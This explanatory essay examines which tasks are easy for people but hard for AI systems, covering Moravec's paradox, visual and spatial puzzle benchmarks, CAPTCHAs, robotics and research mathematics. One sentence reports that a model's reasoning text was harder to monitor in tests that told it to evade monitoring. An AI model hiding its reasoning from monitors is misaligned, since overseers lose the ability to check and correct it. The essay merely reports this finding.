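# Tasks That Are Easy for People and Hard for Machines, and Whether People Can Model Machine Reasoning

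## What makes a task easy or hard for a person or a machine?

The difficulty of a task depends on who or what attempts it, and people and machines often fail at different tasks. Two 2026 results for Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, show how wide the difference can be. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) set 85 visual puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle and listing the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1% correct, at about 34 seconds a puzzle, while Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Yet the same model scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, according to the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, estimates in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher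 in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and that the hardest take several days.

Those two scores come from different conditions. Epoch AI's standard set-up lets a model write and run Python code, while the 3.5% comes from runs without tools. When Zhang and colleagues let Fable 5 write its own image-processing code, it solved 50.6% of the puzzles, and each puzzle took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63. So tools close roughly half the gap. Even with them, the model does better on problems for specialists than on puzzles that people finish in half a minute.

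This mismatch raises two questions. The first is which tasks differ in difficulty for people and machines, and why. The second is whether people can form a good mental model of a machine, meaning the beliefs they use to predict what it will do. Anyone who relies on a machine needs such a model, but it isn't obvious that people can form a good one when the machine's failures look so little like their own. Answering either question requires a way to assess how hard a task is.

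### Measuring difficulty

Most studies measure difficulty by the failure rate. For people, this is the share of a stated group who get a task wrong, so it depends heavily on which group is chosen. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) takes its error rates from a nationwide exam cohort. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that statisticians derived from secondary-school students' answers in a mathematics competition. The rope study had only three participants, which is a much weaker basis for judging difficulty.

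For machines, the failure rate is the share of attempts, or of systems, that fail under stated conditions. These conditions can change the rate a lot. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 spatial puzzles that a player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as moving a sofa around a corridor corner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.1% of single attempts, but it solved all three versions it tried for only 58.4% of the tasks. People's success rate also fell, from 94.1% to 84.8%.

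A failure rate doesn't measure confidence. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) found images with the same accuracy but very different reported confidence. They also rightly object that researchers often measure difficulty for a machine by the probabilities it outputs and difficulty for people by how much a group disagrees, then compare the two as if they were the same quantity.

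The other common measure of difficulty for people is time, usually how long a skilled person needs. This measure is rough. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest problems take several days, but its older post, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, says that experts can need weeks for Tier 4. Some of the time may also be unrelated to difficulty. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) notes that a task can take 30 minutes simply because software is compiling.

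Clock time is an even worse measure of difficulty for machines, since it depends on the provider's hardware. Researchers therefore tend to count computation, often in tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, divide all the tokens a model generated on a problem by the number of correct answers it produced. The total rightly includes failed attempts, because the median failure used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead tries to exclude padding, by measuring difficulty as the length of the shortest opening stretch of a model's written reasoning that already leads to the right answer.

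Human time and machine computation rise together on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, but at different speeds. Holmes and Schmitt fit the relation

machine tokens = a × (human time)^b

and get b = 0.644 for GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. A problem that takes people ten times as long therefore costs the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. The fit covers only problems that the model solved at least half the time, and the human times come from the five fastest solvers of each problem, so it describes strong people and a model on its good days.

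The amount of training needed is a fourth possible measure. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 55,000 recorded solutions to their kind of puzzle, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. The human players needed no such practice, but they had a lifetime of experience moving objects, so the two amounts are hard to compare.

These measures can conflict on the same task. People need about 33 seconds on the *TuringSpace* puzzles. Astra writes an average of 319 tokens of reasoning per attempt and fails 25.9% of the time, while Kimi K3, a model whose parameters are public, writes 24,015 tokens and fails 68.0% of the time. Astra fails about four times as often as people do, although the puzzles would count as trivial for it if difficulty were measured by computation. Across the ten models that Ding and colleagues compared, those that wrote more reasoning solved fewer puzzles.

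Token count and error rate usually agree better within one model than across models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write more on the problems they get wrong more often. Token count therefore gives some indication of which tasks are hard for a given model, but it is a poor way to judge which of two models has more difficulty with a task.

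### Four combinations

Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and there are examples of each from late 2026. Ordinary CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and image grids that websites use to keep out automated visitors, are now easy for both people and machines, since Ding and colleagues report that current systems largely solve them. Unsolved mathematical conjectures are hard for both. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. One of them, Astra, resolved 3% of the problems.

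| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Ordinary CAPTCHAs | Tracing a rope through a tangle: people 5 out of 5, each of six models 0 out of 5 without tools (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Hard for people** | FrontierMath Tier 4: hours or days for a specialist, 97.6% for Astra (OpenAI) | Open Erdős problems: 3% for Astra (Adamczewski and Bloom) |

Where to draw the line between easy and hard is a matter of choice. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, calls a task easy for people if a skilled user needs less than 30 minutes, and easy for machines if five models average more than 70% of the available marks. It describes its machine thresholds as illustrative. With these cut-offs, machine difficulty broadly follows human difficulty, except that most tasks that are easy for people are still hard for the models.

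Tasks also move between cells, so any claim that a task is hard for machines needs a date. CAPTCHAs worked for years because they were in the top right cell, easy for people and hard for machines. Tasks in the bottom right, which are hard for both, can move too. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* reports that on November 20, 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis while working with the model Claude. The proof runs to roughly 250,000 pages, and mathematicians have yet to confirm it.

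### Programs, networks and language models

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody chose. To count the enclosed areas in a picture of a net, a programmer can have the computer mark the pixels that look like strands, count the junctions (V) and the strands between them (E), and calculate E − V + 1. This formula gives the number of enclosed areas in any connected net whose strands meet only at junctions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs code by itself, used this method on a realistic picture with a cobblestone texture. The texture caused errors in the pixel-marking step, so the program found 56 junctions and 67 strands instead of 68 and 77, and answered 12 instead of 10. Although a model wrote this code, anyone who reads code can trace the wrong answer to the counts that went into the formula.

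A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, with no such list of instructions for the task. A picture or a text goes in as numbers, layers of multiplication and addition transform them, and the resulting numbers represent an answer. The answer depends on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic. A large network has billions or trillions of them, and they typically start out random. A training program then compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this a huge number of times.

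Ding and colleagues' small model shows what the builders do and don't write down. They began with an existing network of about nine billion parameters and adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −(1/Z) × Σ log p(correct token | everything before it)

Here each token is a piece of a recorded mouse command, p is the probability that the network gives to it, and Z is the number of such tokens. L falls when the network gives more probability to the recorded command. The formula has no terms for sofas, corners or which object hides another. Training still raised the success rate, so the network learned something useful, which exists only as changes to the values of billions of numbers. The builders chose the arithmetic, the examples and the measure of error, but they didn't write rules for seeing in three dimensions. They probably couldn't have, which is much of the reason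 for training a network.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer, reason and act. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, a procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats. Models that accept pictures convert them into tokens too. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. For this reason, Lugoloobi and colleagues treat a model's difficulty with a question as a probability, which they estimate by asking the question many times.

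Many language models also write step-by-step text, known as reasoning text or chain of thought, before their answer. It reads like a person's working, but it may not match the process that produced the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning text was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow how it works. A company can make its system opaque by keeping it secret, but a network can be opaque even when all its parameters are public. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded the numbers inside several models after the models had processed a mathematics question but before they generated any text. A simple formula applied to those numbers could partly predict how often the model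 would succeed, and could predict even better how hard students had found the question. The two predictions carried different information, so the network's internal numbers reflect the difference between human and machine difficulty.

### Three ways to know a machine

"Modelling a machine's reasoning" can mean predicting its outputs, predicting its errors, or knowing the steps it takes. People treat these as the same thing, perhaps because someone who can do one of them for another person can often do the others. If a colleague explains how she does long division, a listener can usually work out what she will answer and where she is likely to make mistakes.

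A person can quite easily predict a machine's outputs or errors without understanding its internal process, or predict that it will err without knowing what it will output. In two of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the player must say which parts of two panels differ. At its three highest effort settings, GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, answered "none" on nearly every item. Somebody who has noticed this can predict almost all of its outputs, and also its errors, since it will be wrong wherever there is a difference, without knowing what happens inside the model. On the rope puzzles, the same person could safely predict that the model will fail, but not which wrong list of labels it will give.

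Following a model's reasoning steps doesn't guarantee a good prediction of its answer either. Ding and colleagues describe a puzzle about where a falling block will land. The model's reasoning text concluded with the correct cell, but the model then submitted a different one, which it had picked at the start. A reader who followed the reasoning would have expected the model to submit the correct cell.

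Mathematicians faced the reverse situation in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The release included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution. So experts can have good reason to expect a result to be right while they are still working out which argument supports it.

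Most people who deal with an AI system have never seen its internal computation and have no long record of its answers, but they can imagine doing the task themselves. This works tolerably well for predicting other people, who have similar eyes and memories. It would work for machines if the same tasks were easy or hard for both. That is true in the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, where the method gives the right forecast for a bad reason. The method fails in the other two cells. A person who traces the rope easily will trust the machine too much, and a person who can't begin the mathematics will trust it too little.

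Even experienced professionals can misjudge how hard a task will be for a model. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a guide for people who design tests for AI agents, warns that trying a task on real models often shows that a supposedly hard one is easy, or the reverse. Imagining doing the task is an even less reliable way to predict how a model will fail. Someone who imagines comparing two panels might expect to miss an occasional small difference, but would hardly expect to answer "none" almost every time.

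## Why did researchers think that easy tasks are hard for machines, and were they right?

By the 1980s, people who built robots knew that machines were bad at many things a toddler can do. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

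The claim came from years of frustrating laboratory work. Moravec (1984) recalls in *Mobile Robots* that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost at the first attempt. Researchers then attached cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers. With luck, the new programs could find and grab a bright block on a dark table. Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a scene with clean walls and a few smooth objects. The Stanford Cart, from about the same time, computed for 15 minutes before each one-metre move, so it took about five hours to cross a large room.

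Other researchers made claims that are easy to confuse with Moravec's. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, was mostly interested in why people misjudge their own abilities. He wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." He also suggests in the book that consciousness is involved mainly when other mental systems start to fail. People therefore notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work well, so their offhand judgements about which abilities are simple are unreliable.

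Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the same university, blamed the researchers' tastes. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he said that early AI had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, and had left out what small children do without effort, such as telling a cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Language Instinct* (1994), summing up 35 years of work on AI as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Pinker's version is not limited to the two groups of skills that Moravec had compared, which makes it much harder to defend.

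### The evolutionary argument

Moravec thought that evolution explained the pattern. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, restates the argument from his book, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection had a long time to improve the parts of the brain that do this.
2. Those parts now work so well that people don't notice the work. Everyone has them, as do most animals, so nobody finds them impressive.
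3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so people do it slowly and with effort.
4. How hard a task feels therefore depends on how good our mental equipment for it is, and says little about how much computation the task needs.
5. A computer has none of this inherited equipment, so its builders must supply all the computation. Seeing turns out to need a great deal of it, and chess much less.

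The fourth step is the most convincing, and it would hold even if Moravec had the evolutionary dates wrong. The fifth is less convincing because it assumes that a builder can supply reasoning separately from everything else. In *Mind Children*, Moravec calls reasoning a thin veneer that works only because much older knowledge of how to see and move supports it. If he is right, a machine without that knowledge should reason badly about anything other than chess.

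Moravec knew that this happened in practice. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, since it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, he says that the founders of AI made a "giant mistake" when they tried to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought alone. So the popular summary, that reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard, leaves out that Moravec also considered common-sense knowledge hard for machines.

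### Moravec's numbers and forecasts

Moravec also tried to calculate how far behind the machines were. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system. Some of its cells detect edges and motion, and computer vision programs had steps that did roughly the same job. To match the retina's results at the retina's speed, he estimated, a computer would need a billion operations per second. He then scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, a factor of about 10,000:

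10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ operations per second

According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), the computers that AI researchers used in the mid-1980s performed about a million operations per second, which made them a thousand times too slow to imitate a retina and ten million times too slow to imitate a brain. But computers were much better than people at arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of π by hand and published the record in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits.

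These numbers are rough. When Moravec later scaled up by volume instead of by neuron count, his estimate for the brain rose tenfold, to 10¹⁴. The method also counts only the computation needed to do the job roughly as existing vision programs did it, and a better program might need far less. Still, the estimate gave him a set of dates, which most versions of the paradox lack.

Moravec later recalled that in *Mind Children* he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. His 1991 essay adds a timetable for robots. The first generation (2000–2010) would climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. Later generations would learn from experience (2010–2020), rehearse tasks in simulation (2020–2030) and finally reason (2030–2040). He also expected ordinary AI programs that reasoned to become "quite superhuman" within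 about 40 years, by the early 2030s.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, says that his near-term projections had held up well with "one big exception", the absence of robots that help around the house. Small companies had built cleaning and security robots that followed prearranged paths, but customers didn't want them. He then predicted small home vacuum robots by 2005 and more versatile machines by 2010. Vacuum robots did arrive, but versatile robots that could clean the bathroom and then cook dinner did not, at least not close to his schedule.

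The computing power, however, came roughly when Moravec expected. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second and says that a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, has similar raw power. Even the low end of that range is ten times what Moravec estimated in 1988 would be needed. If slow computers had been the only obstacle, his household robots should exist by now.

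### From an explanation to a forecast

Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms than current AI for some tasks, because AI systems already use at least as much computation and far more data. He then asks which tasks those are, and this fixes a weakness in Moravec's argument.

Erdil points out that our genes don't have room for the billion years of experience that Moravec described as encoded in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, so it is more than 100,000 times too small to specify each connection. At most it can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. On this view, evolution improved the network's design and training method rather than training the network itself, and each person learns to see and move within a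 lifetime.

A skill's age alone would also wrongly predict that some tasks are hard for machines. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that being better at the task must have greatly improved survival or reproduction. Being good at communication helps little when no one else in the species is good at it, so selection for it was weak until human culture developed. Vision and movement meet both conditions, while mathematical research meets neither.

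He also suggests a sign by which to recognise heavily optimised skills. Where selection has been strong, people should differ little from one another, and they tend to call such tasks easy. Where it has been weak, the best people should be far ahead of the median person, as they are in chess. Hence his rule: the larger the gap between the median and the best people after equal training, the earlier a machine is likely to do the task. He expects AI to take over these kinds of work relatively early:

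- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing, music and digital art
- parts of senior management that people can do remotely

Automation comes later for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but that alone doesn't give them the same protection.

One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the rule by pointing to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose motor skills are far beyond what almost anyone could reach with training. Another replied that walking and running are the proper examples. The best marathon time is about two hours, and an ordinary person could walk the distance in about nine, a ratio of only 4.5. But 4.5 times as much thinking time wouldn't let an ordinary person beat a top chess player. That's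 a reasonable reply, but the result depends heavily on which skill one picks and how one measures the gap. The rule would be more useful if someone had fixed those choices before looking at what machines can do.

Erdil published his forecast in December 2024, and by late 2026 Astra had solved nearly all of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. This fits his predicted order well. It is weaker support for the evolutionary explanation, because his forecast also depends on how much training data AI systems can get. Computers can often check a proof or a numerical answer, which makes practice easy. They can often check code too, and there are huge public collections of it to train on. A forecast based only on training material would therefore also have put mathematics and programming early.

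### Narayanan's critique

In the most thorough attack on the paradox, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) says that no one has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. Researchers who say that the paradox holds have skipped this step and relied on the tasks that happen to interest them.

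Those tasks come mainly from two of the four cells, the ones where a task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Measuring how bright a picture is and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both, and programmers handle thousands of such jobs that nobody writes about. Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts and finding exact solutions to NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case, are hard for both, so few serious researchers work on them. By contrast, a skill that people have and machines lack is clearly possible, which makes it a good target for research. Companies can also make money by improving what machines can do and people find hard, such as searching the web.

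A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are 100 tasks in total:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 40 | 10 |
| **Hard for people** | 10 | 40 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mixed cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Each total is 50, so

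r = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = +0.6

Human difficulty is a good guide here, and gives the right forecast for 80 of the 100 tasks. Now suppose that researchers ignore the 80 matching tasks as boring or hopeless. The 20 that remain give

r = (0 × 0 − 10 × 10) / √(10 × 10 × 10 × 10) = −1

Anyone who looks only at those 20 will conclude that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, although the tasks haven't changed.

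The correlation can be negative even if researchers keep some of the matching tasks. If they keep k tasks from each matching cell, the formula simplifies to r = (k − 10) / (k + 10). The correlation is about −0.33 when k = 5, zero when k = 10, and positive when k is larger. Its sign therefore depends on which tasks researchers choose to study, even when the full set of tasks is the same.

This is a strong objection to Pinker's version and to any claim that tasks in general follow a reverse order. It also creates a difficulty for Narayanan, because nobody can show that the true correlation across all tasks is +0.6 or any other number. There is no agreed list of all tasks, and he says himself that the matching cells contain endless numbers of them. Studies that measure the correlation on a particular set of tasks are useful, but their results depend on which tasks were chosen.

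It is still surprising that some important tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Early AI researchers expected that once machines could do what professors find hard, they would soon manage what children find easy. A single robot that needs five hours to cross a room refutes that expectation, however many boring tasks are easy for both or hard for both. The sentence in *Mind Children* made a similarly modest claim.

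### Is reasoning easy for machines?

Narayanan's other main objection is to the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec admired STRIPS, the planning program that Stanford researchers wrote for the robot Shakey. STRIPS built plans out of basic robot actions, each listed with the conditions it required and the changes it would cause. For example, it could work out that to push a block off a platform, the robot should first push a wedge against the platform and drive up it. Narayanan says that such programs work only in narrow domains with a complete set of rules. Shakey's surroundings, with their clean walls and few objects, were about as close to such a domain as a real room can be.

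Narayanan argues that reasoning in open domains like law or scientific research needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. He suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning. He also thinks the limits on machine reasoning may come from outside the machine. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but no one can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, and a medical system is limited by existing medical knowledge. He calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, though he says he might be wrong.

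By late 2026 that last claim looks too strong, at least for mathematics, which is a kind of scientific research and so falls within the area that Narayanan described as unsolved. The evidence against it is Astra's score on FrontierMath and the solution by OpenAI's system to the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The solution counts as evidence only if it holds up despite the mismatch that Hansen's team found.

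He could reasonably reply that mathematics fits his explanation, because a computer can check a formal proof, which provides the quick and accurate feedback that law lacks. Even in mathematics, Astra solved only about two of the 68 open Erdős problems. Still, these results show that the division into closed and open domains is too coarse. Finding a proof is open-ended in a way that chess isn't, because mathematicians have no list of permitted moves that leads to a new theorem, yet checking the proof is routine. None of these results shows that a machine can judge a legal dispute or run a company.

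Moravec's record on reasoning is also mixed. His forecast of superhuman reasoning programs by the early 2030s now looks fairly good for mathematics. But he expected the progress to come from better versions of the reasoning programs he knew, and it came instead from networks that learned from huge amounts of text.

### Image recognition

Vision used to be the standard example of the paradox. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but programs didn't match people at marking every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Computers could therefore do a task that almost nobody can do mentally about 60 years before one that small children can do, as Moravec's argument predicts.

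Object recognition later stopped being a good example of a task that is hard for machines. Narayanan recounts that machines became much better at it around 2012 or 2013 because of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He adds that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas before *Mind Children* appeared, but had lacked the use of GPUs, graphics chips that can do a very large number of calculations at once.

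Moravec was partly right. He had said since the 1970s, correctly, that vision needed vastly more computing power than AI laboratories had. But in his 1991 essay he included neural nets, which later transformed machine vision, in a list of well-publicised fads, along with fuzzy logic. He said that every approach on the list gave some simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

The breakthrough is also a problem for the evolutionary account. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, useful for survival, that nearly everyone has, so by Erdil's criteria it should be among the last that machines acquire. But machines matched people at marking objects in photographs about a decade before they could solve research-level mathematics problems. Erdil can answer that very large amounts of training data make up for worse algorithms, and his forecast allows for this. In that case, though,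 a skill's age is little help in predicting when machines will acquire it, unless we also know how much training data is available for it.

The breakthrough didn't solve all of vision either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models failed to trace ropes through a tangle, though they are far better at naming what is in a photograph than anything that existed in 1991. People think of both recognising a rope and following it with the eye as just looking. But "perception" covers several tasks that turned out to differ greatly in difficulty for machines, and an argument that treats them as one ancient skill can't explain the difference.

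### Robots

Robots are now the paradox's best remaining example, but much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, which can mislead. In 1984 Moravec described a four-legged machine from the Tokyo Institute of Technology that could climb stairs by raising each foot until it no longer met an obstacle. More than 40 years later, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reported that speakers at a *Fortune* conference in December 2025 said robots that can do backflips often struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

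A demonstration proves only that a robot succeeded once. If a robot succeeds in 10% of attempts and its makers film 30 attempts, the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, said at the conference that popular videos of humanoid robots don't show how the makers trained the robot or whether it would work in an uncontrolled setting.

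Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. He showed a video of one of his company's robots skipping along a pavement and noted that it was interacting only with the ground. A person picking up a bottle or walking up stairs, however, constantly uses vision to correct the movement. If this is right, backflips are easier for robots than stairs because the robot has less to react to, and how hard people find backflips is irrelevant.

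Both speakers earn their living from robotics and were optimistic about its future, so their admission that simple tasks still cause trouble is fairly credible. But it is an opinion from the end of 2025. Neither gave a success rate for stairs or grasping in Gordon's report, so "struggle" could mean that a robot fails one time in ten or nine times in ten.

The difference between those rates matters even more than it seems to for housework, because a chore has many steps. A clip of a robot folding one shirt is therefore weak evidence that it could do the laundry. Moravec noticed this problem with the Stanford Cart, which had to make about twenty accurate moves to complete a typical journey. If the moves are independent and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole journey succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete nine journeys in ten, the Cart would have needed to get each move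 right about 99.5% of the time. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again doesn't need such a high success rate at each step, but it has to be good at noticing mistakes, which is the kind of continuous correction that Pathak says is hard for robots.

By contrast, Narayanan worries that the paradox gives people false comfort about robotics. If they believe that physical skills are inherently hard for machines, they will assume that manual jobs are safe for a long time. He thinks a breakthrough could come at any time, as it did in image recognition, and that societies should prepare for technologies that are already visible instead of relying on forecasts. He points out that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, yet people are only now arguing about what to do for drivers. Pathak says that his field is moving from programming robots to letting them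 learn from experience. Image recognition improved suddenly after researchers made a similar change, and there was little sign of this in its long record of failure before 2012.

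## Which tasks separate people from current systems?

Apart from physical work, people's clearest lead in late 2026 is on tasks that require looking closely, such as following a line, counting, comparing shapes or keeping track of moving objects. The lead varies a lot between tests and can shrink within months. It has almost disappeared on ARC-AGI, a well-known series of puzzles.

### Visual puzzles

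Zhang and colleagues call their test ActiveVision because people solve its puzzles by moving their eyes around the picture and rechecking things. It has 17 tasks with five puzzles each. In one, the player sees a paper template and a piece of linen covered in fabric patches, and counts the beige patches whose outline exactly matches the template's. A program draws every puzzle from random shapes, which determines the right answer, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph.

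The three human participants scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model without tools, solved nine of the 85 puzzles (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks. With so few puzzles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19%, but even 19% is far below the human scores. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per puzzle rose almost a hundredfold. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the picture than without it.

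These results date from July 2026, before Astra came out. TuringSpace, the set of clicking and dragging puzzles from November, includes newer models and shows a smaller gap, with 94.1% for people and 74.1% for Astra. The gap varies widely across the five spatial abilities that Ding and colleagues tested. On puzzles about imagining an object after someone folds, cuts or turns it, people scored 92.0% and Astra 85.3%, a difference of only five attempts out of 75. On puzzles about time, where the player steps through a short clip and must track or predict what moves, people scored 94.7% and Astra 52.0%.

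The effort setting also affects scores more here than in ActiveVision. Those scores come from a medium setting. At its highest setting, Astra solved 83.2% of the puzzles in the one version that Ding and colleagues reran. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from Anthropic, went from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest. Since the people had no time limit, the higher figures are arguably the fairer comparison.

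The lower scores for solving all three versions of a task, 84.8% for people and 58.4% for Astra, don't measure quite the same thing. Each of the three people played a different version, so 84.8% is the share of tasks on which three different people all succeeded, while Astra played all three versions itself. If failures were random slips, the expected shares would be

people: 0.941³ ≈ 83%

Astra: 0.741³ ≈ 41%

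People's failures are close to what random slips would produce, but Astra solved far more tasks on all three attempts than it would have if its failures were random. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks that it repeatedly gets wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, wrote the program behind each of these puzzles, including a correct solution for each version. But it solved the puzzles from screenshots in 65.3% of attempts.

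### CAPTCHAs

Ding and colleagues built their puzzles as CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing tests to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). A CAPTCHA works only while people and machines perform differently on its task, and only if a computer can mark the answers. AI agents now pass most of the older kinds, so designers have had to look for other abilities that machines lack.

Many researchers have turned to tests of spatial understanding. In Spatial CAPTCHA, a recent design, users choose which cube a flat pattern folds into, or what a person in a scene can see. Because the answers are multiple choice, a program can sometimes pass by guessing or by ruling out options. In TuringSpace, users click and drag instead, and a new version of each puzzle is generated from a random number, so memorised answers don't work.

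Even so, it would be a poor barrier against the best model. Suppose that half of a website's visitors are people and half are copies of Astra. Among those who pass, the share of people is

0.941 / (0.941 + 0.741) ≈ 56%

so passing the test raises the chance that a visitor is human only from 50% to 56%. Against Kimi K3, which solves 32.0%, it would raise the chance to about 75%. A gap of 20 points is interesting to a researcher, but a CAPTCHA needs a much bigger one. Designers can't simply make the puzzles harder, because people would start to fail them too. And a program that generates endless puzzles also generates endless practice material. After training on such material, Ding and colleagues' small model overtook Kimi K3, which has more than 250 times as many parameters.

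### Simple questions and tedious counting

To build *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked each student on a graduate AI course for five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots had got wrong in about October 2025. They removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models answered easily, which left 235. Some are about logic, language or everyday knowledge, and some ask for a picture, such as a dog with five legs. They also mention failures to draw a clock that shows a requested time.

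Text-only questions are no longer very hard for the best models. GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of them correctly and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%. On questions that include a picture, Gemini scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 58.7%, and no model exceeded 60% at counting objects in images. The best image generator satisfied 54.8% of drawing requests.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, 20 times each, on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people are willing to work. Human participants do these dull tasks for small payments, and the number of correct answers is supposed to show their effort. The models averaged 100% at adding three numbers of up to three digits, and 27.2% at counting the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones. Belotti and colleagues point out that economists have traditionally considered addition the more demanding task.

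The 27.2% is an average over strong and weak models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted correctly 85% of the time. Each answer had a limit of 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which may have hurt models that would otherwise have gone through the table digit by digit. Small error rates also add up when the count must be exact. A model that reads each digit correctly just over 99% of the time will get the whole table right only about 27% of the time if its mistakes don't cancel out.

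People make such mistakes too. Belotti and colleagues tested only models, and economists chose the task of counting zeros because it takes sustained attention. The task is simple in that everyone knows what to do, but these results don't show that most people would get it right.

### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

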